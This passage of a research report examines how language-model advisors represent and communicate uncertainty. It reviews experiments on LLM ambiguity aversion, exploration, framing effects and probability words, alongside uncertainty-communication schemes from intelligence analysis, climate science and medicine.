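The clearest gain is in predicting disagreement, for which CREDENCE had training labels. The correlations with errors remain weak, and this version was two to three percentage points less accurate than the ensemble. The two signals could still rise and fall together because both depend on the same encoding of the text, so Mukherjee and colleagues go too far in arguing that the signals cannot collapse into one because they come from different parameters. The general approach is still sensible, and a developer who wants to measure ambiguity separately from ignorance should collect separate evidence about ambiguity.

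### What changes with a language model

Suppose a user asks a language model "Which is better, A or B?" and the model, sampled many times, answers A half the time and B the other half. At least three problems could cause this.

| Why the answers vary | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| The model lacks B's test record | Looking up the record |
| "Better" could mean more successful or cheaper | Asking what the user means |
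| The user hasn't said whether they will choose once or ten times | Asking the user |

In the third case the model may know everything there is to know about the options. A is the right first choice for someone choosing once and B for someone choosing ten times. If the model gives each possibility equal weight, its answers will split evenly. Kirchhof and colleagues write the general rule as an average over the tasks t that the user might have in mind, given the conversation x:

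P(answer | x) = Σ_t P(answer | t) P(t | x).

A bigger training set can't remove this kind of uncertainty, because only the user knows the missing fact. The problem is also common. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a 2020 count in which 56% of the test questions in a collection of Google queries were ambiguous. Even "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?" has different answers in different countries.

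Conversation also makes it harder to separate reducible from irreducible uncertainty. An agent's uncertainty about the user is reducible while it can still ask a question. Whatever remains when it stops asking is irreducible, but becomes reducible again if the agent thinks of another question. The engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen argued in 2009 that modellers use such labels mainly to indicate which uncertainties they intend to reduce. Kirchhof and colleagues extend this argument to chatbots, although they accept that the terms remain useful in training, particularly for choosing data, if researchers define them each time.

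The terms "epistemic" and "aleatoric" need to be defined because their usage has drifted. For example, *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) sorts a model's wrong answers into "epistemic" errors, where the reasoning is confident, and "aleatoric" errors, where the model hedges or signals that it is guessing. By the usual definitions, a model's statement that it doesn't know expresses epistemic uncertainty.

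A developer can often identify the problem by changing one thing at a time. They can add B's record to the prompt, specify what "better" means, or state how often the user will choose, and then sample the answers again. If the answers stop varying after one of these changes, the prompt probably lacked that information. This test shows what affects the model's answers, but consistent answers can still be wrong, as they were with Young's ensembles. How models treat options they know little about is a separate empirical question.

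### The estimate an advisor needs

An advisor doesn't need to settle the dispute over definitions. It needs to name a piece of evidence and estimate how much that evidence would improve the choice. The size of the epistemic uncertainty is a poor substitute, as the value-of-information figures showed, and so is the amount by which it would shrink:

| Evidence before the choice | Average variance of the belief about B afterwards | Value if A succeeds 55% of the time | Value if A succeeds 90% of the time |
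|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.050 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 trial of B | 0.040 | 0.025 | 0 |
| 10 trials of B | 0.014 | 0.057 | 0 |

Ten trials remove more than two thirds of the epistemic variance in either case. But if A succeeds 90% of the time, even ten successes in a row would raise B's estimated success rate to only 86%, so the trials can't change the choice. An advisor that ranked its questions by how much epistemic uncertainty they removed would still recommend running the trials.

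The evidence also has to come from the right source. If the patient is a child and all the data would come from adults, "more data on the drug" is too vague. Epistemic uncertainty may matter even when no evidence could arrive in time to change the choice, for example to someone who must commit to B for a hundred tries and dislikes the wide range of possible totals.

These estimates still depend on the model's forecast of what the evidence will show. Training alone gives little assurance that this forecast reflects the model's actual uncertainty. Young cites a proof by Bengs and colleagues that minimising a loss on outcomes does not reward a model for representing its epistemic uncertainty faithfully. However, an advisor can record how much it expects B's estimate to change after the next trial and compare that with the actual change. The predicted change is 0.10, up or down.

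## How do language models treat options they know little about?

An advisor can accurately judge how little it knows about an option and still respond badly, for example by avoiding the option only because its record is short. Researchers have tested language models for such habits with the urns, slot machines and gambles that psychologists use to study people. Most of these experiments record what a model picks when told to choose for itself. Fewer record what it advises someone else to do, and a habit that appears in its own choices may not appear in its advice, or vice versa. The tested models date from 2023 to 2026, and none is among the newest of late 2026.

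### Known and unknown urns

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) offered language models a version of Ellsberg's bet. One urn held 25 red and 25 black balls, the other held 50 balls in an unstated mix, and drawing a red ball won a prize. The models, all open and mostly small, were Qwen3 and Olmo 3 from 2025 and Llama 3.1 from 2024. Most chose the known urn nearly every time, far more often than people typically do. General caution doesn't explain this, because the smaller Qwen3 model, with its reasoning switched on, accepted gambles with known odds almost exactly when their expected value was higher than the guaranteed amount offered instead.

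Because only red paid, a model that assigned a low probability to drawing red from the unknown urn would choose the known one even without ambiguity aversion. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, ruled out that explanation by asking about both colours. Four larger and older models chose the known urn for both red and black in all 100 runs, although no single set of probabilities makes it strictly better for both.

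That test has a different weakness. The printed prompt always lists the known urn first and has no answer for "indifferent", so a model that saw no difference and picked the first option would give the same results. One version of Olmo 3, for example, looked neutral between the urns until Tak and colleagues noticed that it was mostly following the random order of the options.

| | Tak and colleagues | Bini and colleagues |
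|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen3 (4B and 8B), Llama 3.1, Olmo 3 (7B) | GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3 (70B) |
| Released | 2024–2025 | 2023–2024 |
| Winning colour | Red only | Red, then black |
| Order of the urns | Random | Known urn first |
| Choice of the known urn | Nearly always, in most models | Always |

Each experiment makes up for a weakness in the other, though they tested different models, so models of that period likely had a real preference for known odds. Neither experiment measured how strong that preference was. If a model always chooses an option with a known success rate of 50% over B, whose expected value is also 0.50, it may only be breaking ties in favour of the longer record, which doesn't reduce the user's expected value on a single try. Lowering the known rate to 45% would help test this, because a model that only breaks ties should then switch to B.

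A third experiment addresses a different question, though it may seem to contradict the first two. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, on Ellsberg-style urns and estimated how closely their choices followed expected utility, on a scale from random choice to perfect maximisation. Helzner states that the method cannot test for ambiguity aversion, because it assumes that the chooser has a single set of probabilities. A model that avoided an urn because its contents were unknown could look like one that expected to lose there.

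The preference for the known urn can also shift without new evidence about the urns. When Tak and colleagues altered the smaller Qwen3 model's internal activations to induce sadness, it chose the known urn less often, though it chose that urn more often when a prompt told it to act sad. Instructions to be rational may not help much. In Bini and colleagues' tests, telling models to act as rational investors raised the share of rational answers to preference questions by only about four percentage points.

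In both urn prompts, the model chooses for itself, so these experiments do not test whether a model that avoids the unknown urn would also steer a user away from B.

### Settling early

In a bandit experiment, a language model reads the results so far and names the option to try next. Schmied and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* that Google's Gemma 2 models, released in 2024, often settled early on whatever had worked and left other options untried. The models could often work out what a sound exploration rule required but still picked the option with the best results so far. Further training with reinforcement learning made the models explore more.

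With A and B, this habit means choosing A every time, which costs an average of 0.29 successes over ten choices.

*Semantic Bandits* (2026) found that informative option names reduce exploration further. This can be reasonable. If B's name identifies it as a kind of remedy that rarely works, the pessimistic prior may be right, in which case a single trial of B has no value. But a model may also treat a name as stronger evidence than it is. A developer can check for this by replacing the names with neutral labels and comparing the choices.

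The same knowledge of names helps when there are too many options to try. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, found models useful for suggesting candidates in large option spaces, although the models often struggled to pick the best option from past results. A developer could therefore have a language model propose a dozen suppliers and use a bandit algorithm to allocate trials among them. This paper and the one by Schmied and colleagues both first appeared in early 2025, so newer models may explore better.

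When an advisor says "try B to learn more", its stated reason may not match its choice. A September 2026 study of biochemical search compared models' stated intentions to explore with the information their choices gained and found little or no correlation.

To check an advisor in this way, a developer needs to record whether each recommendation gave exploration as its reason and how much the user could learn from the recommended option. That amount is zero for a trial of A and 0.16 bits for a trial of B, the mutual information calculated earlier. If the advisor cites exploration at the same rate for options like A and options like B, the claim carries no information, and a user who gives up 0.05 successes because of it may learn nothing useful. It would be safer to calculate the value of the trial separately and let the advisor mention learning only when that value is positive.

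### Wording and a model's own choices

People often prefer a sure option when a choice is worded as gains, and a gamble when the same choice is worded as losses. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, tested this in models released in 2024 and 2025. In one scenario, 600 people are at risk. The safe option saves 200 of them for certain, and the gamble has a one in three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves no one. In the loss version, the safe option is described as certain death for 400 people, which is the same outcome.

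Before choosing, a model could read up to four of seven cards on topics such as cost, reliability and side effects. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose the safe option under gain wording than under loss wording.

| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 7 |
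| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 66 |

Without cards, the gaps between gain and loss wording were very large. Llama 4 Maverick took the safe option 84% of the time under gain wording and 5% under loss wording. Reading two cards narrowed the gap in every model, but this is weak evidence that information removes the effect of wording. Most of the cards counted against the gamble, which gave the models a reason to choose the safe option under either wording, and the prompt format also changed. GPT-4o-mini's gap also widened again as it read more cards. The cards were free, and the models nearly always took as many as they could.

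Two of the four scenarios gave the gamble's chance of success only as a range, from 10% to 50%. They resemble option B more closely, but they don't test for ambiguity aversion. At the midpoint of the range, the gamble saves 180 units on average and the safe option saves 200, so someone who doesn't mind unknown odds could also choose the safe option.

Reasoning may matter more than extra information. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models and found that conversational models were sensitive to whether outcomes were worded as gains or losses, while reasoning models were not. Chandramouli and Gernand asked all six of their models to answer directly and switched off Gemini's reasoning, so the gaps they measured may be larger than users of reasoning models would see.

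Conversational models in the comparison also chose differently when they saw a list of past payoffs instead of stated probabilities. An advisor could present B in either form, as "50%" or as "one success, one failure". Choosing differently between the two forms can be rational, because a list is only a sample. Some of the lists had 20 payoffs, and a payoff with a 10% chance is missing from about 12% of random lists of that length.

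Replacing numerical probabilities with words can also change models' choices. In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, the newest being GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They offered each model a choice between a prize with a stated probability and the same prize with its chance described only by a word such as "likely" or "doubtful". They took the probability at which the model picked the two equally often as that model's numerical equivalent for the word. They then replaced the probabilities in a standard set of lotteries with words that roughly matched them.

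Most models' general attitude to risk changed little, but their fitted weights on losses and probabilities changed more. Larger models changed less. The matches were approximate. Wang and colleagues also told the two newest models not to calculate expected values, so the shifts might be smaller in ordinary use.

The matching method also mixes a model's interpretation of a probability word with its ambiguity aversion. If a model treats "likely" as equal to a stated 65%, it may interpret the word as 65%, or it may interpret it as 75% and discount it for being vague. An advisor that uses this method to convert "B will probably work" into a number could therefore build ambiguity aversion into B's expected value.

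### The same wording in advice

Users may describe the same odds differently, one as a 60% chance of success and another as a 40% chance of failure. For *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 decision scenarios in health, finance, careers and legal disputes, each with four probabilities of a good outcome. They asked seven models to recommend for or against the action, or to answer "uncertain".

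Switching between gain and loss wording changed the recommendation in 32.4% of cases. Direct changes between "yes" and "no" were rare, at 0.6%. Nearly all the other changes were to or from "uncertain", most often from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording.

| Model | Recommendations that changed with the wording |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% |
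| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% |

Most of these models are from 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 is from 2026, so the problem is not limited to older models. Random variation explains only a small part of it. In a follow-up with three of the models and more conversational prompts, repeating the same prompt changed the recommendation about 7% of the time, compared with 34% when the wording changed.

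Loss wording seems to affect a model's advice differently from its own choices, where it often led models to switch from the safe option to a gamble. But the two experiments are hard to compare because Chandramouli and Gernand forced a choice between a sure thing and a gamble, while Zhang and colleagues asked about a single action and allowed "uncertain" as an answer. GPT-4o-mini, the only model tested in both, did badly in each.

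The models also rated their own confidence from 1 to 5, and the average was 0.35 points higher under loss wording. The evidence had not changed, so these ratings are a poor measure of how much is known about an option. Three people then rated a sample of the answers without knowing which wording had produced them. They found the loss versions more directive and the risks in them greater, but not clearly more certain, so the models' confidence ratings did not closely track how certain the advice sounded.

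Zhang and colleagues removed most of the problem by stating both probabilities in the prompt. The share of changed recommendations in the follow-up fell from 34% to 7%, about the same as when a prompt was repeated. Telling the model to work out both probabilities itself reduced the share only to 23%. An advisor comparing A and B could apply this by always giving A's rate as "55% success, 45% failure".

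Consistent advice can still be bad advice. Most of the scenarios don't say enough about the person's preferences to determine a right answer, so "uncertain" may often be reasonable, but if so, it should be reasonable under both wordings. The scenarios also state exact probabilities, so they show how models advise people about known odds. Models might make different errors with an option like B, whose success rate is itself in doubt.

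### Deciding, asking or deferring

A user who is told only that a model is uncertain doesn't know what to do next. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, gave medical models three more specific options: make a diagnosis, ask for one more piece of evidence, or pass the case to a clinician. They made 200 cases from 50 artificial patient records by presenting each record with 25%, 50%, 75% and all of its evidence. They didn't tell the models how much was hidden.

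Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT 5.6 Terra are the most recent models in any of these experiments. They received identical evidence but did not all choose the same action in 137 of the 200 cases. Qwen asked for more evidence most often. Gemini moved quickly to a diagnosis, making one in 92% of cases once it had three quarters of the evidence. GPT referred cases to a clinician more often than Gemini did.

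The models still disagreed in 37 of 50 cases when they had the full record. Qwen requested more evidence in half of them, which was not necessarily a mistake, since it had not been told that the record was complete. But a hospital that switched models could get many more questions, or many more automatic diagnoses, for the same patients with the same medical evidence.

Yang and Wu tested whether Qwen's questions helped. When Qwen asked, it chose one item from a list of the hidden evidence, and they compared the effect of that item with that of one picked at random. Qwen then made a diagnosis in 68% of cases after seeing its chosen item and in 57% after seeing the random one. That difference is uncertain, since it falls just inside the usual threshold for significance on one statistical test and just outside it on another. Correct diagnoses did not reliably increase.

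Qwen's questions may therefore have made it more willing to commit to an answer without making it more accurate. If so, their value of information would be zero or negative, because patients benefit only if the diagnosis improves. The comparison has only 105 pairs, and in 24 of them the random item was the same one Qwen had chosen, which makes any real advantage harder to detect.

Yang and Wu also ran Qwen with only two actions, diagnosing or abstaining. Adding the option to ask prevented some wrong diagnoses but also lost some correct ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong diagnosis is than a delayed one. The experiment measures when a model will act on its own, not what it would advise a doctor who makes the final decision.

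## How can an advisor state value and uncertainty separately?

When a person makes the final decision, the advisor has to report both how well it expects an option to do and what that expectation rests on. Forecasters, intelligence agencies, climate scientists and medical reviewers have all developed ways to state a judgment and its basis separately. Most of their schemes leave out whether more evidence could change the choice, which a user choosing between A and B needs to know.

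### A precise estimate and its resilience

The simplest way is to state the best estimate without rounding it, then state its resilience, meaning how little more evidence is likely to move it. The philosopher Brian Skyrms wrote about the "resiliency" of probabilities in 1977. For B, an advisor could write, "50%, but ten more tries would typically move this by about 19 percentage points, up or down," and for A, "55%, and ten more tries would hardly change it."

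The 19 points are calculated from figures given earlier. The variance of the belief about B's success rate is 0.050 now and would average 0.014 after ten trials. The difference, 0.036, is the variance of the future estimate as seen from today, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.19.

People more often signal doubt by making the estimate vague, as in "roughly 50%" or "about even". This discards information about the option's value without stating how uncertain that value is, since "roughly 50%" could allow for 45% or for 20%. Rounding can also distort a close choice. To the nearest ten points, A's 55% becomes either 50% or 60%, so its five-point lead over B becomes zero or ten points. The value of one free trial of B would change from 0.025 to 0.05 if A were rounded down, and to zero if A were rounded up, because a success would then only bring B level with A.

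Rounding a probability usually reduces accuracy only slightly. When researchers rounded forecasts from geopolitical tournaments into seven categories, even mediocre forecasters scored worse, but rounding to the nearest ten percentage points measurably hurt only the best forecasters. Precision matters most when two options are close or when someone will use the estimate in a further calculation.

The main objection is that listeners take precision as a sign of knowledge. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews research showing that listeners treat multiples of five as approximate and a number like 52 as exact, and that speakers round on purpose when they want to commit themselves less. An advisor that puts an obscure option at 47.3% may therefore sound better informed than an expert who says "about half".

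Defenders of precision reply that the resilience statement corrects this impression, and that if listeners focus on the first number they hear, it should be the most accurate one. Their reply is reasonable, but the correction works only if people take in the resilience statement as well as the number. An advisor can lower the risk by calculating with full precision and showing only as many digits as the comparison needs. Whole percentages are enough for A and B.

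A resilience statement also has to specify the evidence that would change the estimate, because "this could change a lot" is nearly as vague as "roughly". For example, B's estimate would typically move by 10 points after one trial, 19 after ten and 22 after an unlimited number.

### Three meanings of "confidence"

American intelligence analysts already attach a confidence level to their probabilities. In 2002 they judged with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes, which could have meant that the claim was very probable, that the evidence was good or that new information was unlikely to change their minds. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, separate confidence from probability and split confidence into three properties. The table applies these properties to A and B.

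| Property | What it measures | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of available evidence | How much the estimate depends on prior beliefs | Falls from 55.0% to 54.7% under the pessimistic prior | Falls from 50% to 25% |
| Range of reasonable opinion | How widely plausible estimates differ | About 52% to 58% | About 14% to 86% |
| Responsiveness to new information | How far the estimate could move with the time and money available | Hardly at all | About 19 points, if ten trials are possible |

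Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest measuring reliability by comparing the analyst's beliefs with those of someone who started from an uninformed prior. That formula would fail here because an advisor that already starts from the uniform prior would find no difference, so B's two results would count as perfectly reliable evidence. Comparing several reasonable priors, as in the table, avoids this problem.

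Only responsiveness bears directly on whether to wait. Thin evidence and wide disagreement reflect what people know now, but waiting helps only if it brings new information. If nobody can try B before the choice, the user should take A at once, however little anyone knows about B. If a trial is possible, waiting may be worthwhile, provided that the result could change the choice and its value outweighs the harm from the delay.

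Friedman and Zeckhauser illustrate this with the search for Osama bin Laden. In autumn 2010, intelligence officials told President Obama that bin Laden might be living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and Obama asked for more information. By the following spring, the evidence was still circumstantial. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the probability that bin Laden was there at 95%, and the agency's deputy director put it at 60%. But officials had run out of ways to learn more and the chance that the occupants would leave was growing, and Obama ordered the raid.

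Their second case is less clear. In 2007 analysts were almost certain that a Syrian reactor had a military purpose, but it was years away from producing weapons material, so waiting for further study would have done little harm. President Bush decided not to attack. But Michael Hayden, then the CIA's director, recalled that Bush also cited the analysts' low confidence that Syria had a wider weapons programme, which concerns the strength of the evidence rather than the effect of waiting.

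The reliability of evidence matters even though expected-utility theory gives it no direct role. A court needs evidence about the particular defendant, not just a high probability of guilt, and an official who harms someone based on a prior belief will struggle to justify it. Disagreement is useful because it prompts questions. When Obama asked why the estimates differed so much, the deputy director explained that he had become wary of circumstantial evidence after the mistakes over Iraq.

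### Do people use the distinctions?

Friedman and Zeckhauser's first experiment involved 223 national security professionals at the National War College in Washington. Each read about a proposed hostage rescue, a drone strike and a restriction on air travel after reports of a terrorist plot. The researchers randomly varied the probability by 15 percentage points. They also varied whether analysts had much or little reliable evidence, whether the analysts disagreed, and whether further investigation could change their assessment much.

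The supporting information for *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* gives the average effects on four seven-point scales:

| Change in the description | Support for acting | Willingness to delay | Ethically problematic | Hard to defend publicly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability 15 points more favourable | +0.82 | −0.53 | −0.38 | −0.51 |
| More reliable evidence | +0.25 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −0.46 |
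| Less disagreement | +0.39 | −0.46 | −0.30 | −0.38 |
| Less responsive to new information | +0.27 | −0.59 | −0.05 | −0.14 |

Responsiveness had the largest effect on willingness to delay, and its effects on the outcomes in the two right-hand columns were too small to distinguish from chance. The effect of reliable evidence on support for acting also just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. So the officials mostly used each statement where it was relevant, without being told to.

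But learning that the assessment was unlikely to change reduced willingness to delay less when analysts disagreed. It fell from 5.32 to 5.01, which could be chance, compared with a drop from 5.19 to 4.31 when analysts agreed. Friedman and Zeckhauser regard this as a sensible way to handle uncertainty, and it may be, if the officials suspected that more could still be learned. It could also lead people to wait for evidence that isn't coming. An advisor that mentions disagreement about B should state in the same place whether anyone can resolve it before the choice.

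The second experiment asked 1,000 people online to make ten political forecasts each. For every forecast, they gave a probability and rated their agreement with three statements: that they could defend the estimate with reliable information, that reasonable people could give substantially different answers, and that their own answer could change with further study. Their three ratings indicated the same level of confidence only 17% of the time. How the ratings differed also depended on the question. For example, people thought they had good evidence about Hillary Clinton's chances of becoming president and would not change their minds, but they also thought others could reasonably disagree.

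Ordinary users can therefore tell the three properties apart. Neither experiment tested whether the ratings were accurate or led to better decisions. A person who says further study could change their answer may be wrong about that, and nobody had the forecasters study further to find out.

### Doubts about the number and doubts about the evidence

*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) divides epistemic uncertainty into direct and indirect. Direct uncertainty is about a fact, number or hypothesis, and a communicator can express it as a range or a probability. Indirect uncertainty is about the quality of the underlying knowledge, and usually appears as a list of caveats or a rating. B's range of 14% to 86% expresses direct uncertainty. If the seller of B ran both tries, that is a source of indirect uncertainty.

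A Cochrane review of immunotherapy for cancer patients after surgery or radiotherapy reported the treatment's estimated effect and the quality of the evidence separately. The estimated risk of death was 6% lower with the treatment, with a 95% interval from 17% lower to 6% higher, and the reviewers rated the evidence as high quality. The rating applied to the evidence rather than the treatment, so it meant that readers could trust a result showing no clear benefit.

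Omitting indirect uncertainty can have serious consequences. In 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons that did not make clear the intelligence committee's warnings about the sources. The official inquiry found no deliberate distortion but called the lack of clear warnings a serious weakness.

Merging the two kinds into one label causes a different problem. The International Agency for Research on Cancer places processed meat and cigarettes in the same category, "carcinogenic to humans", because the evidence for each is equally convincing. Many people concluded that they are equally dangerous. A "well proven" badge on an AI advisor's options could lead users to make the same mistake, because it would apply both to A and to an option that had failed 900 times in 1,000.

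Sometimes an advisor can turn a caveat into a number. Van der Bles and colleagues describe a method in which experts estimate how biased each weak study might be, and statisticians widen the intervals accordingly. An advisor that has widened B's range to allow for a biased seller should say so, or the user may see the caveat and discount B a second time.

### The scales of the IPCC and GRADE

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses one scale for likelihood and another for confidence. On the likelihood scale, "likely" means a probability of 66–100% and "about as likely as not" means 33–66%. Confidence depends on the quality of the evidence and how much experts agree.

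Both options in the running example would be "about as likely as not" to succeed on the next try, with high confidence for A and low confidence for B. The confidence scale distinguishes the two options, but the likelihood scale is too coarse to show which has the higher expected value. The likelihood categories also overlap, because an event with a probability of 99% is still "likely". A medium confidence level could come from good evidence that experts interpret differently or from weak evidence on which they agree. In Friedman and Zeckhauser's terms, the confidence level combines reliability with the range of opinion and leaves out responsiveness.

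Many medical guideline panels use GRADE, a system with separate ratings for the certainty of evidence (very low to high) and the strength of a recommendation (strong or weak). To set the strength, a panel considers the certainty of the evidence along with benefits, harms, patients' preferences and costs. A recommendation can therefore be weak even when the evidence is high-certainty, for example when benefits and harms nearly balance. A panel may also strongly recommend a treatment on low-certainty evidence if it might save a life and can do little harm.

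Rating the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of the recommendation is close to what an AI advisor needs. But the two ratings are not independent, because low certainty can weaken the recommendation. A user who sees both "low certainty" and "weak recommendation" may therefore count the same uncertainty twice. Users may also read "strong" as describing the evidence. *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health*, a report of two trials during the COVID-19 pandemic, notes that researchers had done little work on how people react to the quality levels themselves.

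A rating of "low certainty" doesn't indicate whether to collect more evidence. The *Evidence Communication Rules for Policy (ECR-P) critical appraisal tool*, published in 2025, offers more help with that decision and treats disclosing uncertainty and stating evidence quality as separate duties. For disclosing uncertainty, it suggests that authors state what they know and don't know, what further research could find out, what people could do in the meantime, and that the recommendation may change.

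### When a language model chooses the words

An advisor built on a language model may replace any of these scales with its own wording. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, August 2026) compared how 19 models and people translate eleven probability expressions into numbers. The models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, but none of the newest models of late 2026. The models tested ranked the expressions in the same order as people and agreed with them about "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". But they gave most of the other expressions higher probabilities than people do. For example, "possible" averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people.

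If a model uses "possible" for something it rates at 51%, a typical reader will underestimate how likely it is. The paper's abstract reports a particular bias for negative words such as "unlikely", but the evidence is thin because the extra gap averaged two percentage points and was not significant when the models also explained their answers.

Earlier work found differences in the same direction. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, tested older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which matched people on some words but not on others. The headline figure in USC Viterbi's *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (2026) is that chatbots use "likely" for a probability of 80%, while people take it to mean 65%.

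Petridis and colleagues also tested whether models convert between numbers and words consistently. They gave each model a number, asked for a word that described it, and in a separate query asked what number the word meant. On average, GPT-5.5's answers were 4.5 points away from the original number and Claude Opus 4.5's were 6.6 points away. Four smaller models had larger errors than the 25 points expected from always answering 50. Even GPT-5.5's error is a problem for A and B, because their expected values are only five points apart and converting them to words and back could easily erase or reverse the difference.

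A model can also use a word differently from how it defines it. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, looked at how often GPT-4o's answers to science questions were right when it used various expressions, and fitted a probability to each one. "Very likely" came out at 36%, while people put it at 85%. This is compatible with Petridis and colleagues' finding that models rate such words too high, because they asked models what the words mean rather than measuring how often the answers were right. A model could define "very likely" as 90% and still use it mainly for questions it tends to get wrong. But the fit covers only one set of questions, and some of its values are hard to take literally, such as 0% for plain "likely".

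The roles in a conversation also affect how models express uncertainty. Ulmer and colleagues put the same 250 trivia questions to six commercial models while varying the roles of model and user. With neutral roles, most models expressed uncertainty in either words or numbers, or not at all. When the model played a citizen addressing a monarch, it almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both forms. Because the questions were the same, the extra hedging carried no information about the answers.

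Asking the model for numbers instead of words only partly solves the problem, because the accuracy of its stated percentages also varied widely with the roles. In *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026) are working on ways to get models to express uncertainty about their own probabilities. Where an option has a record, as A and B do, it is safer to calculate the figures outside the model and insert them into a fixed sentence, so that the model can explain the figures but not choose them.

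### Three versions of the same advice

The first version is the kind of blurred advice that a user might get today:

> I'd go with A. B looks promising, but it's a riskier choice.

This message gives the right answer for someone choosing once, but it leaves out both expected values and the length of both records. "Riskier" has several meanings, and the user can't tell that here it refers to the lack of evidence. The message also doesn't suggest that B might be worth trying.

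The second version separates value from uncertainty:

> I expect A to succeed 55% of the time and B 50% of the time. A's figure comes from 1,000 tries and is unlikely to change. B's comes from only two, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 86%. There is about a 43% chance that B is better than A.

Here the user can see that A's lead is small and uncertain. But someone choosing once and someone choosing every week would get the same message, although they should start with different options. The message gives the range of opinion about B but not how responsive that opinion is to new evidence, so the user can't tell whether a test is possible or what it could change. Some users will probably take the 43% as a reason to gamble on B, and others will take the wide range as a reason to avoid it permanently.

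The third version adds the evidence that would change the choice, and the horizon over which it would pay:

> If you will choose only once, I recommend A. I give it a 55% chance of success, against 50% for B. B's figure rests on just two tries, so one more success would raise it to 60%, above A, and one more failure would lower it to 40%. If you will choose ten times and see each result before the next choice, I recommend trying B first, then going back to A if it fails or staying with B for now if it works. I'll update this advice after each result. I expect this plan to give about 5.8 successes on average, compared with 5.5 from choosing A every time. With only three choices, the two plans are almost equal. This assumes that trying B takes no extra money or effort.

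This version omits some of the second's detail, including the range and the 43%, because the user no longer needs it to decide. It also leaves out the prior. If most options of B's kind had done badly, the best plan for ten choices would be to take A every time, so an advisor with any doubt about the prior should add a sentence about it. The version also doesn't cover where B's two results came from, which would matter if the seller had picked them, or how the user feels about a first try that is slightly more likely to fail. The third message is several times longer than the first, and a user in a hurry may read only "take A" or only "try B first". The advisor can shorten it by asking how many times the user will face the choice and giving only the part that applies.

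## How do people read uncertainty in displays and AI advice?

Readers may take a carefully worded recommendation differently from how its author meant it. Experiments on this measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse: trust (what people say about a number or its source), reliance (how far their decisions follow the advice), and decision quality (how good those decisions are). These can move in different directions. For example, if an advisor is often wrong, a user who trusts it less may rely on it less and so make better decisions.

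### Ranges and verbal hedges

Scientists and journalists often leave out uncertainty because they fear that admitting it will cost them trust. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested that fear in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global temperature. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a verbal hedge (the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower"). They then rated the number and the people behind it on seven-point scales:

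| Average rating | Estimate only | With a range | With a verbal hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The range made the number seem more uncertain without a significant loss of trust, while the hedge lowered trust in the number by one point. Across the four online experiments, ranges lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations on average, and hedges lowered it by 0.55. Hedges also lowered trust in the source by 0.21 standard deviations, while ranges had no measurable effect on it.

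Readers may have had good reason to trust the hedged number less. They could see from the range that the estimate was good to within about 5%, but "somewhat higher or lower" didn't indicate how large the error might be. This is a reason to write "14% to 86%" for option B rather than "this figure is uncertain".

But people seemed to notice the presence of a range more than its width. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range in a second experiment, participants did not find the number significantly more or less uncertain. Each participant saw only one number, with nothing to compare it to. An advisor would show A's 52–58% next to B's 14–86%, which may make the difference in width easier to notice, but the experiments didn't test that.

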